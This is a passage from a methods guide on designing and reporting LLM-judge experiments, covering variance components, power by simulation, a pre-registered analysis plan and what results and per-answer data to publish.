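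4. Take the variance of the judges' average shifts and subtract the part that the pair and repeat terms explain. The remainder is σ²_judge.

The subtraction in step 3 is important because an average of two answers still contains prediction noise. Wang tested the corresponding correction on MATH500 with five answers per question. Without it, estimates of data noise were typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

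Five judges give only a rough estimate of σ²_judge, so it is sensible to plan for a higher value as well. The pilot should use the same prompts and judges as the main study, because the relative sizes of the variance components differ between tasks. Messing found that differences between three judges accounted for 44% of the variance of an average safety score, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Much of that judge variance would cancel out when measuring a shift in scores.

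A pilot can also reveal faults. One of Messing's MMLU prompts lacked an instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Scoring those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 3% to 70%.

### Power by simulation

The variance formula gives the power of a pooled shift, but not of a sign test with shared baselines, missing verdicts and a rule for zeros. Simulation handles all of these, as it did for Card and colleagues' single comparisons:

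1. Choose the numbers of judges, items, conditions and repeats, and an average shift, such as 2 points.
2. Draw a true shift for every judge and a shared response for every item, with the spreads found in the pilot.
3. Turn these into probabilities and draw the verdicts. Use the same baseline verdicts for all of a judge's cells if the real study will.
4. Run the planned aggregate test on this artificial grid, including every exclusion, and record whether it is significant.
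5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times. The share of significant results is the power.
6. Set the average shift to zero and do it all again. The share of significant results is now the false-positive rate.

The null run in step 6 shows whether the test is valid for this design. *Balance of power*, a simulation study of experiments on human participants, reports such runs alongside its power figures and found significant results in 4.8% and 5.3% of simulated experiments without an effect, close to the intended 5%. With 1,000 repetitions, an observed rate between about 3.6% and 6.4% is consistent with a true rate of 5%. The ordinary sign test on cells with shared baselines would clearly fail, because its false-positive rate is about 16%.

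A run can set the average shift to zero in two ways. If the treatment affects no judge, the run tests the global null. If it affects judges in different directions that average to zero, the run tests a claim about judges in general. A method can pass the first run and fail the second. For example, with five judges, four independent cells per judge, and true judge shifts that vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a pooled test that allows only for noise within cells would be significant 28% of the time.

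The answer is only as accurate as the assumed spreads, so the researcher should try several values. Buran and Čadek found in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated runs often vary more than the binomial distribution predicts, especially for AI agents. A simulation that leaves out this extra variation will overstate the benefit of repeats.

Researchers with data from an earlier grid can estimate power without some of these assumptions by drawing random subsets of its judges and items and running the test on each. *How Many Participants?* also estimated power from existing data, for 19 effects in eight reaction-time datasets and many combinations of participant and trial numbers.

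### A plan fixed before the data

After using the simulation to choose the design, the researcher should write down the analysis plan before collecting any verdicts for the main study. Here is a possible plan for five judges, four notices and 300 items, with four baseline answers per item.

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Claim | The notices change the verdicts of these five judges on average |
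| Primary test | Pooled shift, with equal weight for all 20 cells |
| Direction | Two-sided, because a notice could make judges stricter or more lenient |
| Unit of clustering | The question, so that all responses to one question stay together |
| Zeros | They stay in the pooled shift. A secondary sign test leaves them out and states their number |
| Smallest shift of interest | 1 point. The effect counts as large enough to matter only if the whole 90% interval lies beyond it |
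| Missing verdicts | A judge's item counts only if it has a verdict in both conditions |
| Results for single cells | Exploratory |

The claim needs to be chosen first because it determines which sources of noise the test must include. NIST warns that benchmark reports often confuse different notions of performance. A claim about five particular LLM judges is different from a claim about LLM judges in general.

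A single primary test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. The researcher can still examine every cell, notice and judge, but should describe any patterns as ideas for a later study. These analyses are exploratory because nobody chose in advance which cells to test, though the cells may still be important.

Clustering can matter more than any other part of the plan. In Miller's analysis of DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for related questions tripled the standard errors. If the 300 items came from only 60 questions, the simulation should include that clustering too.

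The smallest shift of interest also affects how large the study must be. If randomness in the answers is the only noise, the power to show that a true 2-point shift exceeds 1 point rises from 41% to 72% with the four baseline answers. Reaching 80% power requires more items.

If the plan has to change, for instance because a provider withdraws a model partway through the study, the paper should state what changed, when, and whether the researchers had already seen the results.

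### What to publish

The main table or an appendix should show every cell, including those with no shift. An average cell of the running example would look like this:

| Shift | 95% interval | Changed with / against the effect | Items | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | −1.9 to +5.9 | 21 / 15 | 300 | 5.6 |

Readers can run McNemar's test themselves if they have the number of verdicts that changed in each direction. The pooled shift should be reported with the same two counts and the number of clusters.

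The paper should also state which sources of noise each interval covers. Messing reanalysed the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 tasks. The leaderboard's published intervals reflect only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When the intervals also account for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, they overlap for all 16 pairs.

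*Ask Which, Not How Good* checked 628 papers and found that fewer than one in four reported whether the evaluation had been run more than once. It estimated that only 46 to 67% gave uncertainty of any kind.

A file with one row for each answer is the most useful of all. Each row should give the judge and its exact version, the condition, the item, the question the item came from, the repeat number, the date, and the verdict or the reason it is missing. Readers can then calculate the correlations between cells, shuffle the condition labels by item, and estimate all four variances for their next study.
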